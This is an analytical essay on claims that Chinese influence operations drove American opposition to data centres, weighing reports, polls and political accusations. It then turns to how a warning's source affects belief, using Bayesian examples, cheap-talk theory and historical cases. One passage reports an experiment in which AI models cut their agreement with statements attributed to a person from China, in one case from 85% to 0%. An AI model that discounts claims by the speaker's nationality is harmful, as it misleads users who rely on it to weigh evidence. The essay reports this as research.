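OpenAI depends on data centres, and described them in the report as a foundation of American technological leadership. It would have benefited from finding that foreigners had stirred up the opposition to them, so its admission that the campaign had no meaningful effect is easier to believe than its remarks about the campaign's significance. Outsiders can check what appeared on X, but they have to trust OpenAI about who the operators were, because only OpenAI can see what the operators typed into ChatGPT.

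### The same campaign in August

In late August X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. It said that 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that could manipulate the debate. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* covered the news but added that opposition to data centres was "very real".

Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts in an archive of suspended accounts. He searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's examples, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts that had no engagement, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Some of X's examples had appeared in OpenAI's report two and a half months earlier, so X had at least partly rediscovered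 the Data Center Bandwagon. Citing the two announcements as separate campaigns counts some of the same posts twice.

X's announcement has had 3.2 million views, so far more people have heard about the campaign from X than ever saw the campaign itself.

X published no figures on how many people the 200 accounts reached, and didn't explain what the other 199,800 were doing. Its owner, Elon Musk, also has AI companies that run on data centres. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at Stanford University, complained that politicians were already inflating the 200 accounts to 200,000. She wrote in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". In 2022 Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333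 (84%) got no likes.

The posts misled readers mainly about who wrote them. The capacity auction they linked to did end at the highest price the rules allowed, and electricity prices rose 6.9% in the year to February 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate in Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*. Developers dispute that data centres are to blame for rising prices, as E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reports. Americans were debating this long before the fake accounts joined in.

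Chinese operators had run a similar campaign in 2022 against companies that process rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. China dominates the industry. Fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company planning a plant in Texas, and later a Canadian and an American firm. Some posed as Texans and warned of cancer and birth defects. Mandiant, a security company, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute both concluded that the aim was to damage China's competitors.

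OpenAI argues that the two cases fit a pattern, because China's five-year plan made rare earths a priority the year before the rare earths campaign, and the Communist Party made AI one shortly before the attacks on OpenAI. The comparison suggests a motive, but it also suggests that such campaigns achieve little, since Mandiant found that the rare earths posts attracted limited engagement.

### What the Bitcoin Policy Institute joined together

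The theory of Chinese involvement became popular before most of this evidence appeared. On 5 May, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described China as an all-purpose bogeyman for people who opposed slowing down AI. A month later, still before OpenAI's announcement, *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (Axios, 2026) reported that industry groups were blaming bots run by China and other countries.

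The most influential version came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency and wants the United States to lead in computing infrastructure. In the institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on 18 May 2026, Sam Lyman described three "vectors" of foreign influence: foreign state media, a group of American nonprofits that receive money from a businessman in Shanghai, and European billionaires. These differ so much that evidence about one is of very little use in judging the others.

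In October 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for a rise in American energy prices, and the state newspaper China Daily ran a similar article the following March. At the time, the Chinese government was paying up to half of the energy costs of its own AI data centres. Lyman is right to call this a double standard. But CGTN and China Daily publish under their own names, so this is propaganda rather than a covert campaign, and they were repeating what American newspapers had already reported.

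Alethea, a Washington company that tracks online threats, found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June, a small fraction of what those media published about AI. It also found covert Russian activity, including two invented stories about data centres in Armenia. Richards (2026) reviewed Alethea's examples in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, an article for Tech Policy Press, and found that nearly all translated or reposted American journalism and research, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact and that it would be "dishonest" to suggest otherwise. But it had warned in its analysis that such activity, if unchecked, could lead to stalled permits.

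Neville Roy Singham, an American Marxist who lives in Shanghai, sold his software company in 2017 and gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between then and 2023. A *New York Times* investigation in 2023 found that groups in his network published one another's articles and closely followed Chinese government positions. Singham shared an office with a Chinese media company and attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad. His groups supplied about a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an anti-war organisation co-founded by his wife. CodePink criticised two of Meta's data centre projects in January 2026.

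Singham seems to have had plenty of money of his own, so whether his groups are front organisations depends on whether Beijing directs them. Nobody has published proof that it does. By the end of June 2026 the Justice Department had not charged any of them under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, the law it used against W. E. B. Du Bois in 1951, but Fox News reported that it had opened a grand jury investigation. A grand jury can demand bank records, which would be much better evidence than a comparison of articles.

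The European donors have the weakest connection to China. They include Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire who has lived in Wyoming for decades, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva. Lyman wrote that foreign-linked charities had put more than $2 billion into American advocacy groups, and that a "significant portion" now went to groups driving the campaign against data centres. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley traced the sum to grants made mostly over ten years to hundreds of groups working on climate, health, conservation and other causes. Most of the money arrived before the data centre boom. Some recipients later opposed data centres, as one would expect of climate groups. Masley found that the American Energy Institute's smaller figure, $39 million for 12 organisations, also covers general grants over many years.

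Lyman connected the Oak Foundation to China through the foundation's grants for "greening" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building roads, ports and power stations abroad. One grant, in 2018, was for $1 million. China was then the largest public lender for coal power in the developing world, so a climate charity had an obvious reason to fund this work.

The reports' claims are also hard to reconcile with what opponents of data centres were asking for. In December 2025 more than 230 organisations signed a letter calling for a national moratorium, and Lyman suggested that the bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced 107 days later showed signs of coordination. Masley found only two signatories with even loose ties to Singham's network. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without comparable AI safeguards, which would include China, and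 a Chinese influence campaign would have had little reason to ask for that.

### Adding up $23.6 billion

Lyman's second report, published on 29 June, tried to show that the Singham network had an effect. It described 21 local campaigns in 14 states that involved the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party whose leaders overlap with those of Singham's nonprofits. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the party had been a critical force in campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of investment across five projects.

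| Place | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The village declared the project "not feasible" in January 2026, and the developer withdrew |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits for data centres |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city council refused to annex the site, and the project moved to land outside the city |
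| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The city council refused to rezone the land |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew minutes before a vote |

DeForest accounts for half of the total. Masley reports that a residents' group led the opposition there, that the party "provided support", and that a news investigation into the developer's confidentiality agreements also contributed. The Tucson project is going ahead on county land. Without DeForest and Tucson, the total falls to $8 billion, including $5 billion from the Maryland case.

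The party does seem to have made a difference in Prince George's County. The local public radio station described it as leading the fight, its members trained residents to canvass, and their petition collected more than 20,000 signatures. This is the best evidence that people connected with Singham's network influenced a decision about data centres. But Masley points out that Lyman didn't find that Singham funds the party, which dates from 2004, well before he began funding the network. The party also joins almost every large left-wing protest, so it might have campaigned in Maryland without him.

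### From reports to Congress

On 4 June the Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June, citing "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns", as Gizmodo (2026) reported. OpenAI had not yet published its findings, so they relied mainly on Lyman's first report and on one by another group, Power the Future, about European donors. They also cited an estimate that opponents had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia. The estimate covers opposition of every kind, but readers of a letter about foreign influence could easily take it as a measure of what foreigners had achieved. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the request and called the evidence "compelling".

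In a letter to the Justice Department on 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) conceded that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources, but asked for a full investigation of a foreign network "led by the Chinese Communist Party". He cited Lyman's first report and the *New York Times* investigation, but went further than Lyman did. Lyman had quoted a Delhi police charge sheet, in a case about an Indian news site, that called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Cotton presented this accusation as something that "various investigations have found". His next paragraph links the $2 billion from European charities to "this campaign", so a reader could easily think that the money came from China.

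On 21 July six House members sent the Justice Department another letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). They cited OpenAI's report when they wrote that foreign-linked groups "may be shaping" the debate over AI, although OpenAI had found that the accounts it closed had no meaningful effect. They also summarised Lyman's three vectors and asked the department to check whether groups that campaign on data centres or chip exports should register as foreign agents.

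Lyman testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 15 September. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), he cited X's figure of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had opposed data centres, and repeated the $23.6 billion figure. He also warned against treating every opponent as part of a foreign campaign, and said Americans had genuine concerns that "need to be heard". The subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, wanted to expose hidden funding without restricting free speech. Its senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny, but thought Congress should also examine Trump's foreign business relationships and the administration's handling of chip exports.

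Eight days later Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, who chair two other House committees, urged the Internal Revenue Service to look into China-linked money in the data centre debate. The IRS decides whether nonprofits keep their tax exemptions. Nomani and Mizell (2026) reported the request in the Fox News article *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. The headline implies that the dispute had begun before China intensified it.

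Senior officials were less careful. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told an industry audience that the opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Trump said of the backlash that "a big part of it is China". Both had a motive to say so, since the administration wants data centres built quickly and its own voters are divided over them. In a Gallup poll cited by Fortune (2026), 63% of Republicans opposed building them, compared with 75% of Democrats.

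### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah groups

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from *Shark Tank*, wanted to build a data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, on a site about twice the size of Manhattan. Hundreds of people protested when the county approved it in early May. O'Leary then said on Fox News that his team had studied IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named a progressive nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and several people connected to them. He also used a graphic from Lyman's report in a video, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*.

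The claim was weak on its face, because Instagram and X don't show the public which IP address a post came from, and an address would at most reveal where somebody connected, not who was paying them. O'Leary spoke of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* cites tax documents showing that the nonprofit's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in earlier years. The nonprofit's staff mocked the accusation in a fundraising video that featured a hammer and sickle. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate Strategies told NPR that nobody paid the firm to post about the data centre, "let alone any foreign government".

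On 25 June O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China or its Communist Party funded either group or the people he had named. Fox News broadcast a correction. According to Masley, both groups and all but one of the people listed in the statement sued O'Leary for defamation. By then O'Leary had agreed to build on a much smaller site after objections from the president of the Utah Senate.

O'Leary had to retract because he named people who could sue him. Burgum spoke of dark money without naming a recipient, so nobody could sue him and make him produce evidence. A speaker risks less by accusing opponents in general, so such an accusation is a weaker sign that he has evidence.

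### What the polls show

If Chinese accounts had turned Americans against data centres, opposition should have grown after the accounts appeared and among people who saw them. The published polls don't record what people had seen online, but they do show when opinion changed. Three pollsters have figures from before and after a large shift.

| Poll | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, registered voters on a data centre near them | August 2025: evenly split | May 2026: 71% against, 21% in favour |
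| University of Pennsylvania, Americans on new data centres in their area | February and March 2026: 49% against | August 2026: 61% against |
| *Washington Post*, Virginians on new construction | 2023: 69% in favour | April 2026: 35% in favour |

The Virginia figures come from Lyman's own first report. Not every poll shows majority opposition. In a Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cited in June, 40% of Americans favoured data centres in their area and 32% opposed them, so the wording and the choice of respondents matter. But the Pennsylvania survey measured a rise of 12 points between early spring and August, which would be more than 30 million adults. The 90 posts that Linvill found can't account for a change that large months later, because they all dated from January and X had probably suspended the accounts before they gained any followers.

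Opposition was also strong before the accounts existed. By the middle of 2025 local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects. Masley traces the most common complaint, about water, to articles in Bloomberg and the *New York Times* that May. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, has followed the debate across several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that Americans were leading the debate online. She had seen no organised or large foreign campaign except a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, possibly only for advertising money.

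Some politicians who acted against data centres also deny that China influenced them. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data-centre construction in his state in August, when the projects needed about five times as much power as Texas could supply. He accepted that China was trying to influence the debate, but said on Fox News that his decision had come from "listening to and working with constituents". Abbott would naturally prefer to credit Texans rather than Chinese propaganda, but anyone can check the power shortage he gave as a reason.

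Masley's scepticism deserves some weight because he thinks the opponents of data centres are mostly wrong, and could have used claims of a Chinese plot to discredit them. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. That is a reason to check the reports, but not all the evidence comes from such companies. Lyman's institute isn't a technology company, and Linvill, who isn't building data centres, confirmed that the posts existed.

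### What small campaigns reveal

People who worry about Chinese influence can accept all these figures and still argue that a failed campaign reveals what China wants. OpenAI makes this argument. It sees the accounts as a test of messages, which operators will repeat because they can always insert them into a genuine debate about prices. The work reports partly support this, since they describe plans to build believable accounts that would last for years on several platforms. A team that learned from its mistakes might do better. DiResta scorns exaggerated claims about the campaign but still thinks platforms should remove such networks before they gain credibility.

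But it is unclear whose intentions the accounts reflect. OpenAI linked the Data Center Bandwagon to a contractor for provincial governments, not to the leadership in Beijing. Linvill thinks the Chinese government probably wouldn't have used an American company's chatbot if it were serious about covertly shaping this debate. A contractor that has to show its clients a certain number of posts each month may pick whatever Americans are already arguing about. Linvill also found that Chinese bots in general hardly discussed the subject, and that state media were much more interested in promoting China's own data centres.

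The campaigns that investigators know about may also be the clumsiest. OpenAI can only catch operators who use its products, and it reported in February that operations linked to Chinese police preferred Chinese open-weight models running on their own computers. The Trump administration has closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda, and X no longer gives researchers the data that Twitter did. With fewer people looking, the lack of evidence for a successful campaign is less reassuring than it would have been in 2022. Linvill can't rule out that China secretly pays influencers to oppose data centres, but he doesn't see why it would need to.

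A campaign might also matter without changing national opinion. A few hundred people at a meeting can change a county council's mind, and a small, disciplined party can help to bring them there. Prince George's County is therefore a more important case than the bots, although it appeared in far fewer headlines. If the grand jury found that Chinese officials had directed the money behind Singham's groups, and that some of it had paid for the canvassing in Maryland, the county would have a good reason to ask who had organised the petition. It would still have to decide whether the signers were right about their electricity bills.

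## How the source of a warning changes whether people believe it

If the Prince George's County council learned that Beijing had paid for the petition against data centres, its members would probably take the petition less seriously, and they would be partly right to. Most people can't check a warning about a complicated technology themselves, so they judge it partly by who gives it. Experiments show that people don't always give the speaker the weight that probability theory suggests they should.

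### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, fits on one line:

P(real | warning) = P(real) × P(warning | real) ÷ P(warning)

P(real | warning) is the chance that a danger is real once somebody has warned about it. P(real), the prior, is the listener's estimate before the warning. P(warning | real) is the chance that this speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, and P(warning) is the overall chance that they would give it, whether or not the danger is real.

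Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and can't examine the evidence. A rival government that would gain from limits on the system warns about it. The rival would give this warning with probability 0.9 if the system were dangerous and 0.75 if it weren't. The overall probability of a warning is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.78, and the listener's belief should rise from 20% to 0.18 ÷ 0.78, or about 23%. The table repeats this calculation for other speakers.

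| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival government that gains from it | 0.90 | 0.75 | 23% |
| An independent expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| An expert with a 10% chance of speaking for that government | 0.81 | 0.255 | 44% |
| An expert with an even chance of speaking for it | 0.85 | 0.475 | 31% |

The government's warning provides almost no evidence of danger because the government would probably have given it even if there were no danger. It still raises belief in the danger slightly, since even a self-interested speaker is a little more likely to warn about a danger that is real.

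The expert's warning is much stronger evidence because the expert seldom raises a false alarm. It still raises belief only to 50% because the danger was unlikely to begin with. In 100 cases like this one, the danger would be real in 20, and the expert would warn about 16 of them. The expert would also give 16 false alarms in the other 80 cases, so half of the warnings would be correct.

In the last row, the expert has the same evidence and may be perfectly honest. Only the listener's suspicion has changed, and it removes nearly two-thirds of the warning's effect. The first doubts lower belief the most for their size. A 10% suspicion lowers belief by six points, while raising suspicion from 50% to 100% lowers belief by only eight more.

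Giving the warning also makes the expert look less independent, a problem that experts who never say anything alarming don't have. A government mouthpiece would warn in 78% of cases and an independent expert in only 32%, so a listener who first thought it 50% likely that the expert speaks for the government should now think it about 71% likely.

Silence can also be evidence. If the rival government would gain from giving a warning but doesn't, belief in the risk should fall from 20% to about 9%, a bigger change than the warning would have caused.

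### Cheap talk between rivals

In the example above, the probabilities are assumed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased sender can convey to a receiver who knows about the bias. In their model, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a cheap-talk message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and a sender wants the receiver to act as if it were 10 points higher than it is. The receiver cannot trust exact reports. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add 10, the receiver would learn to subtract 10, and the sender would add more. But the sender can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 30. The receiver then acts as if it were 15 or 65, the middle of each range.

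Suppose a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and a sender who knows its level wants the receiver to act as if it were 10 points higher. The sender reports either "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30), and the receiver acts on the average for that category, which is 15 or 65. If the danger is 20, the sender wants the receiver to act on 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the sender honestly reports "low." If the danger is 50, the sender wants 60 and honestly reports "high." The boundary is at 30 because a sender there wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. With a bias of 5 points instead of 10, the sender could use three categories. With a bias of 25 or more, the receiver learns nothing from the report.

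Crawford and Sobel showed that when a speaker's interests differ from the listener's and the listener can't check the speaker's claims, the speaker can credibly convey only a rough range in which the truth lies. More information gets through as their interests become closer. A mildly biased government may therefore be unable to credibly convey anything more precise about AI than vague warnings of "serious, even catastrophic" harm, though an insincere government can use the same words.

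According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender with the same interests as the receiver can reveal everything, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, the messages convey no useful information. The notes credit Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, with seeing the difference in 1960. The United States and China are between these extremes on AI. Neither wants to lose control of its systems, but each would like the other to slow down more. Washington should therefore give some weight to a Chinese warning about an accident that could hurt both countries, and very little to a Chinese claim about how many chips China needs.

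*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because listeners can verify it. The American government's tests of Chinese open-weight models come fairly close to the second case, since outsiders can repeat many of them. Sceptical readers of the results should worry less about invented scores than about which tests the government chose to run.

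Economists have tested the theory in laboratory experiments, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) review in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey with the same title as the 1982 paper. In a well-known 2006 experiment, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found that senders told the truth more often, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. But players in a laboratory are usually anonymous. When people know that a message comes from an enemy, they often trust it too little.

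### The same plan from Reagan and from Gorbachev

In the 1980s the psychologist Constance Stillinger and her colleagues asked American pedestrians about the same plan for drastic cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons, but varied who had supposedly proposed it.

| Supposed author | Thought it favoured the United States or was even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
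| Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

American support for the missile proposal was 10 points higher when it was attributed to Reagan than to neutral analysts, and 36 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses this tendency to judge a proposal worse because an adversary made it. In a 2002 study, Israeli Jews also rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

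Part of the 36-point drop may have been reasonable. A pedestrian who knew nothing about warheads could reasonably assume that Gorbachev wouldn't propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union. But that would make the plan bad for the United States only if the two countries' interests were exactly opposed, and they weren't, because neither wanted a nuclear war. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from sound inference and how much from dislike. The Israeli result is harder to justify, because the people who actually wrote the plan had Israel's interests in mind and the participants could read what it offered.

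Reactive devaluation also helps explain why a joker clause works. If half the public already distrusts any plan the rival proposes, a government needs only a weak excuse to reject one.

### Protesters with foreign backing

Accusing a movement of taking foreign money links it to an adversary. Political scientists measured the effect on 2,563 American adults in August 2020 and 2,664 Canadians in the spring of 2021. Everyone read about a protest by 5,000 people against an oil or gas pipeline that threatened a community's water. Some then read that their country's intelligence agencies were 75% or 100% certain that Saudi Arabia, Norway or Russia had helped the protesters in order to sabotage the country's fossil fuel industry. The others read that there had been no interference.

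Reading about interference raised the share of people who strongly agreed that the government should arrest and severely restrain the protesters by 6.8 percentage points in the United States and 8.4 in Canada. It lowered the share who strongly agreed that the government should give in to the protesters' demands by 5.1 points in the United States and 3.7 in Canada. These changes are modest, but participants read just a few sentences about interference.

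The details of the accusation hardly mattered. Alleged support from Norway did about as much damage as alleged support from Russia, training about as much as money, and help that began after the protests started about as much as help that came before. The timing should have mattered, since help that arrives after the protests start can't have created the movement. The effect was larger among people with strong environmental views, perhaps because they felt betrayed. One Canadian wrote that if the protest was "just a make work project financed by the Saudi government", the protesters should go home.

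The accusation seemed to hurt the protesters more than their cause, because participants' views on environmental policy didn't change. It is reasonable to think less of a compromised messenger without changing one's view of the issue, but a cause still suffers if the public stops listening to the people who argue for it.

Participants in this experiment had stronger reasons for suspicion than the public usually gets. They read a finding by intelligence agencies that included a hostile motive, whereas Kevin O'Leary only talked about IP addresses when he accused the Utah groups. People may react less to a claim like his, or more if they hear it every week.

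Protesters' actions can make an accusation against them more believable. In a survey experiment among Iranian intellectuals for a dissertation at Arizona State University, Asadzadehmamaghani found that foreign diplomatic support was likely to reduce support for protesters who had also called for international help, because the government's usual accusation of collusion then seemed credible.

### Experiments with AI

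The experiments on AI have more mixed results. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds in April 2026. The chatbot always argued against the participant, about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Half the participants debated "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from an American company, and half debated "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were the same OpenAI model.

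The Chinese label didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, although the researchers had predicted before collecting any data that it would. Participants trusted the Chinese chatbot's intentions less before the conversation but thought it just as competent. They changed their minds by about as much and didn't argue back more.

People seem to rely on the label when they have little else to judge by, and the pedestrians in the 1980s had only a short description of the plan. Someone who spends several minutes on an argument can judge its content. But a Chinese company has nothing obvious to gain from persuading an American that social media makes people stupid, and a chatbot that argued for lifting chip controls might have met more resistance.

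Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, found that the source of a message mattered very little when neither source was an enemy. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text from a scientist or a journalist, on AI's environmental benefits or its energy use. On a scale from −100 to 100, the energy-use text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 30 points when it came from a journalist and 28 when it came from a scientist. This suggests that a plain message about electricity can change opinions without a trusted source.

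Much of the research on AI and China measures which policies people want, not how they react when the other country proposes them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older study from the AI policy research group GovAI, tested messages about an arms race between the two countries. Most had little effect, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

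In a trade experiment with 4,181 people in the United States and China, participants reacted more strongly to stories of the other country breaking its promises than to stories of it keeping them, and saw it as less trustworthy afterwards. Politicians who accuse a rival of breaking its promises in a trade dispute may therefore also make its warnings about AI harder to believe.

AI models also discount claims because of their source, which matters as more people ask chatbots what to believe. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements when these were attributed to "a person from China". In one case, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with Beijing. But someone who contradicts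 their own government usually takes a risk, which is a reason to take them more seriously.

### The limits of a single survey

Participants in experiments like these typically read a claim once and answer within minutes. Outside a survey, the accused can reply, friends can disagree, and most people never hear the accusation. A single survey also can't show whether an effect lasts, or whether someone who ticks "strongly agree" would vote differently. Gorbachev's name probably wouldn't have had the same effect in 1982, when he was little known abroad, so a Chinese label won't necessarily lower support by 36 points in 2026.

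The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than the speaker does. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 American voters, 57% wanted to ban data centres from their area when the alternative was centres with no AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. That 19-point gap is more than twice the shift in strong support for arresting the pipeline protesters.

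Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters would rather have stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The result might be closer with a different question, such as one that included how much of the lead the US would lose.

Some studies lack a comparison group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk in a Harvard audience rose from 50% to 70% after a talk. These people had chosen to attend, and without a similar audience that heard a different talk, it is hard to tell whether the argument or the occasion changed their estimates. Those who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least, perhaps because they had heard the arguments before.

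### When discounting becomes an error

A listener who can't check a claim is right to discount it when the speaker would gain from being believed. Normally, though, the discounted warning shouldn't leave the listener thinking the danger is less likely than before. Someone who thought a danger 20% likely and drops to 10% because a rival government warned about it is treating the warning as evidence of safety. That makes sense only if the rival would be more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is one. This can happen, since a government that found a real weakness in its rival's systems might keep quiet and exploit it. But the listener needs a reason to think so in the particular case, beyond disliking the government.

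The figures in the table apply only when listeners have to take the speaker's word. It is a worse mistake to ignore evidence that came with the warning, as China's Foreign Ministry did when it answered Amodei without mentioning the rogue agents.

People also make the mistake of discounting the views of everyone who agrees with a rival. If ten engineers run their own tests and reach the same conclusion as a foreign ministry, their findings deserve much more weight than the ministry's claim, even if the ministry quotes all of them. Ten newspapers that copy the claim add no weight to it.

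### Using endorsement as a weapon

A domestic opponent who wants a warning ignored can exploit this without proving that the expert works for a foreign government, because in the example even a 10% suspicion was enough to lower belief. Politicians who called opposition to data centres a Chinese campaign only needed people to suspect that it might be one. The accused expert has a much harder task, because removing the suspicion completely takes good evidence.

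An adversary can do similar damage with praise. Researchers measure the effect with endorsement experiments, in which every version describes the same policy but names a different supporter. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) tested AI models in place of people, using a shared customs platform as the policy and choosing the supporter at random from Russia, China, the United States and the European Union. The difference in support between versions shows the effect of the name. If a foreign government's endorsement reduces support for a policy, that government can harm the policy by backing it in public. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin said, with a smile, that he supported Kamala Harris for president, and few people thought he sincerely wanted her to win.

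A foreign government's attack on a group can make the group more credible. When Yuri Zhukov of the Soviet Peace Committee denounced the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation in 1982, he gave Western sceptics good reason to think it was independent of Moscow. But a sponsor could exploit this by occasionally criticising its own front organisation. A foreign government can easily praise or denounce anyone, so neither praise nor denunciation is strong evidence of who works for it.

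## What suspicion does to independent researchers

In 1983 the Soviet government began to promote nuclear winter, the American scientific finding that smoke from a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Some people have held the Soviet promotion against the finding ever since. Scientists have had forty years to check it, so we can judge how far the suspicion was justified. AI researchers now face similar suspicion, but their evidence is much newer and harder to check.

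### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the editors of *Ambio*, a Swedish environmental journal, planned a special issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, to write about the atmosphere. Earlier studies had covered blast, heat, fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks pointed out that these studies had overlooked smoke, and that burning cities and forests could produce enough of it to darken the sky and lower temperatures.

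Five American scientists came to the subject by studying Mars, where dust storms absorb sunlight, warm the upper air and cool the ground. In 1981 they asked whether dust from nuclear explosions could do the same on Earth, and after the *Ambio* paper they began to consider smoke as well. They published their results in *Science* on 23 December 1983, in a paper known as TTAPS after the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan.

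Sunlight normally passes through the air and warms the ground. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, so the smoke heats up and the ground cools. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but smoke that rises above the weather can stay much longer. In the main TTAPS scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, the land stayed below freezing for about three months. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which left out winds and most of the warmth that oceans supply, so it overstated the cold.

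Soviet scientists soon reported even worse results, and the press treated these as independent confirmation. But *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret CIA assessment that the agency later released, found that the Soviet research came "almost entirely from US ideas, data, and models". A few computer specialists in Moscow, with little background in climate science, had fed exaggerated American smoke estimates into a simplified American climate model. They privately admitted errors that made the results worse but kept saying publicly that the effects were certain.

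The analysts described a large propaganda campaign that Moscow aimed mainly at Western scientists, hoping they would persuade the public that the US arsenal was already too big. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet author on the subject, testified to the US Congress. The analysts expected Moscow to change nothing about its own missiles in response to the research, and to keep published Soviet research from casting serious doubt on the theory.

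Many people in the West were suspicious too. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, said the arrangements around the research were more consistent with "disguised political purposes" than with honest inquiry. Time reported the same year that some Western scientists suspected Moscow of promoting the theory to help anti-nuclear groups. That suspicion was correct, but it didn't show that the theory was wrong.

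### Did the KGB invent it?

Sergei Tretyakov, the Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, went much further. He said that the KGB had faked the data for its campaign against the Pershing II missiles, and that its influence had led to the Crutzen and Birks paper. His evidence was second-hand. The British science writer Matt Ridley, who thinks the claim is possible, says Tretyakov relied on what colleagues had told him and on research he did at a Russian spy school.

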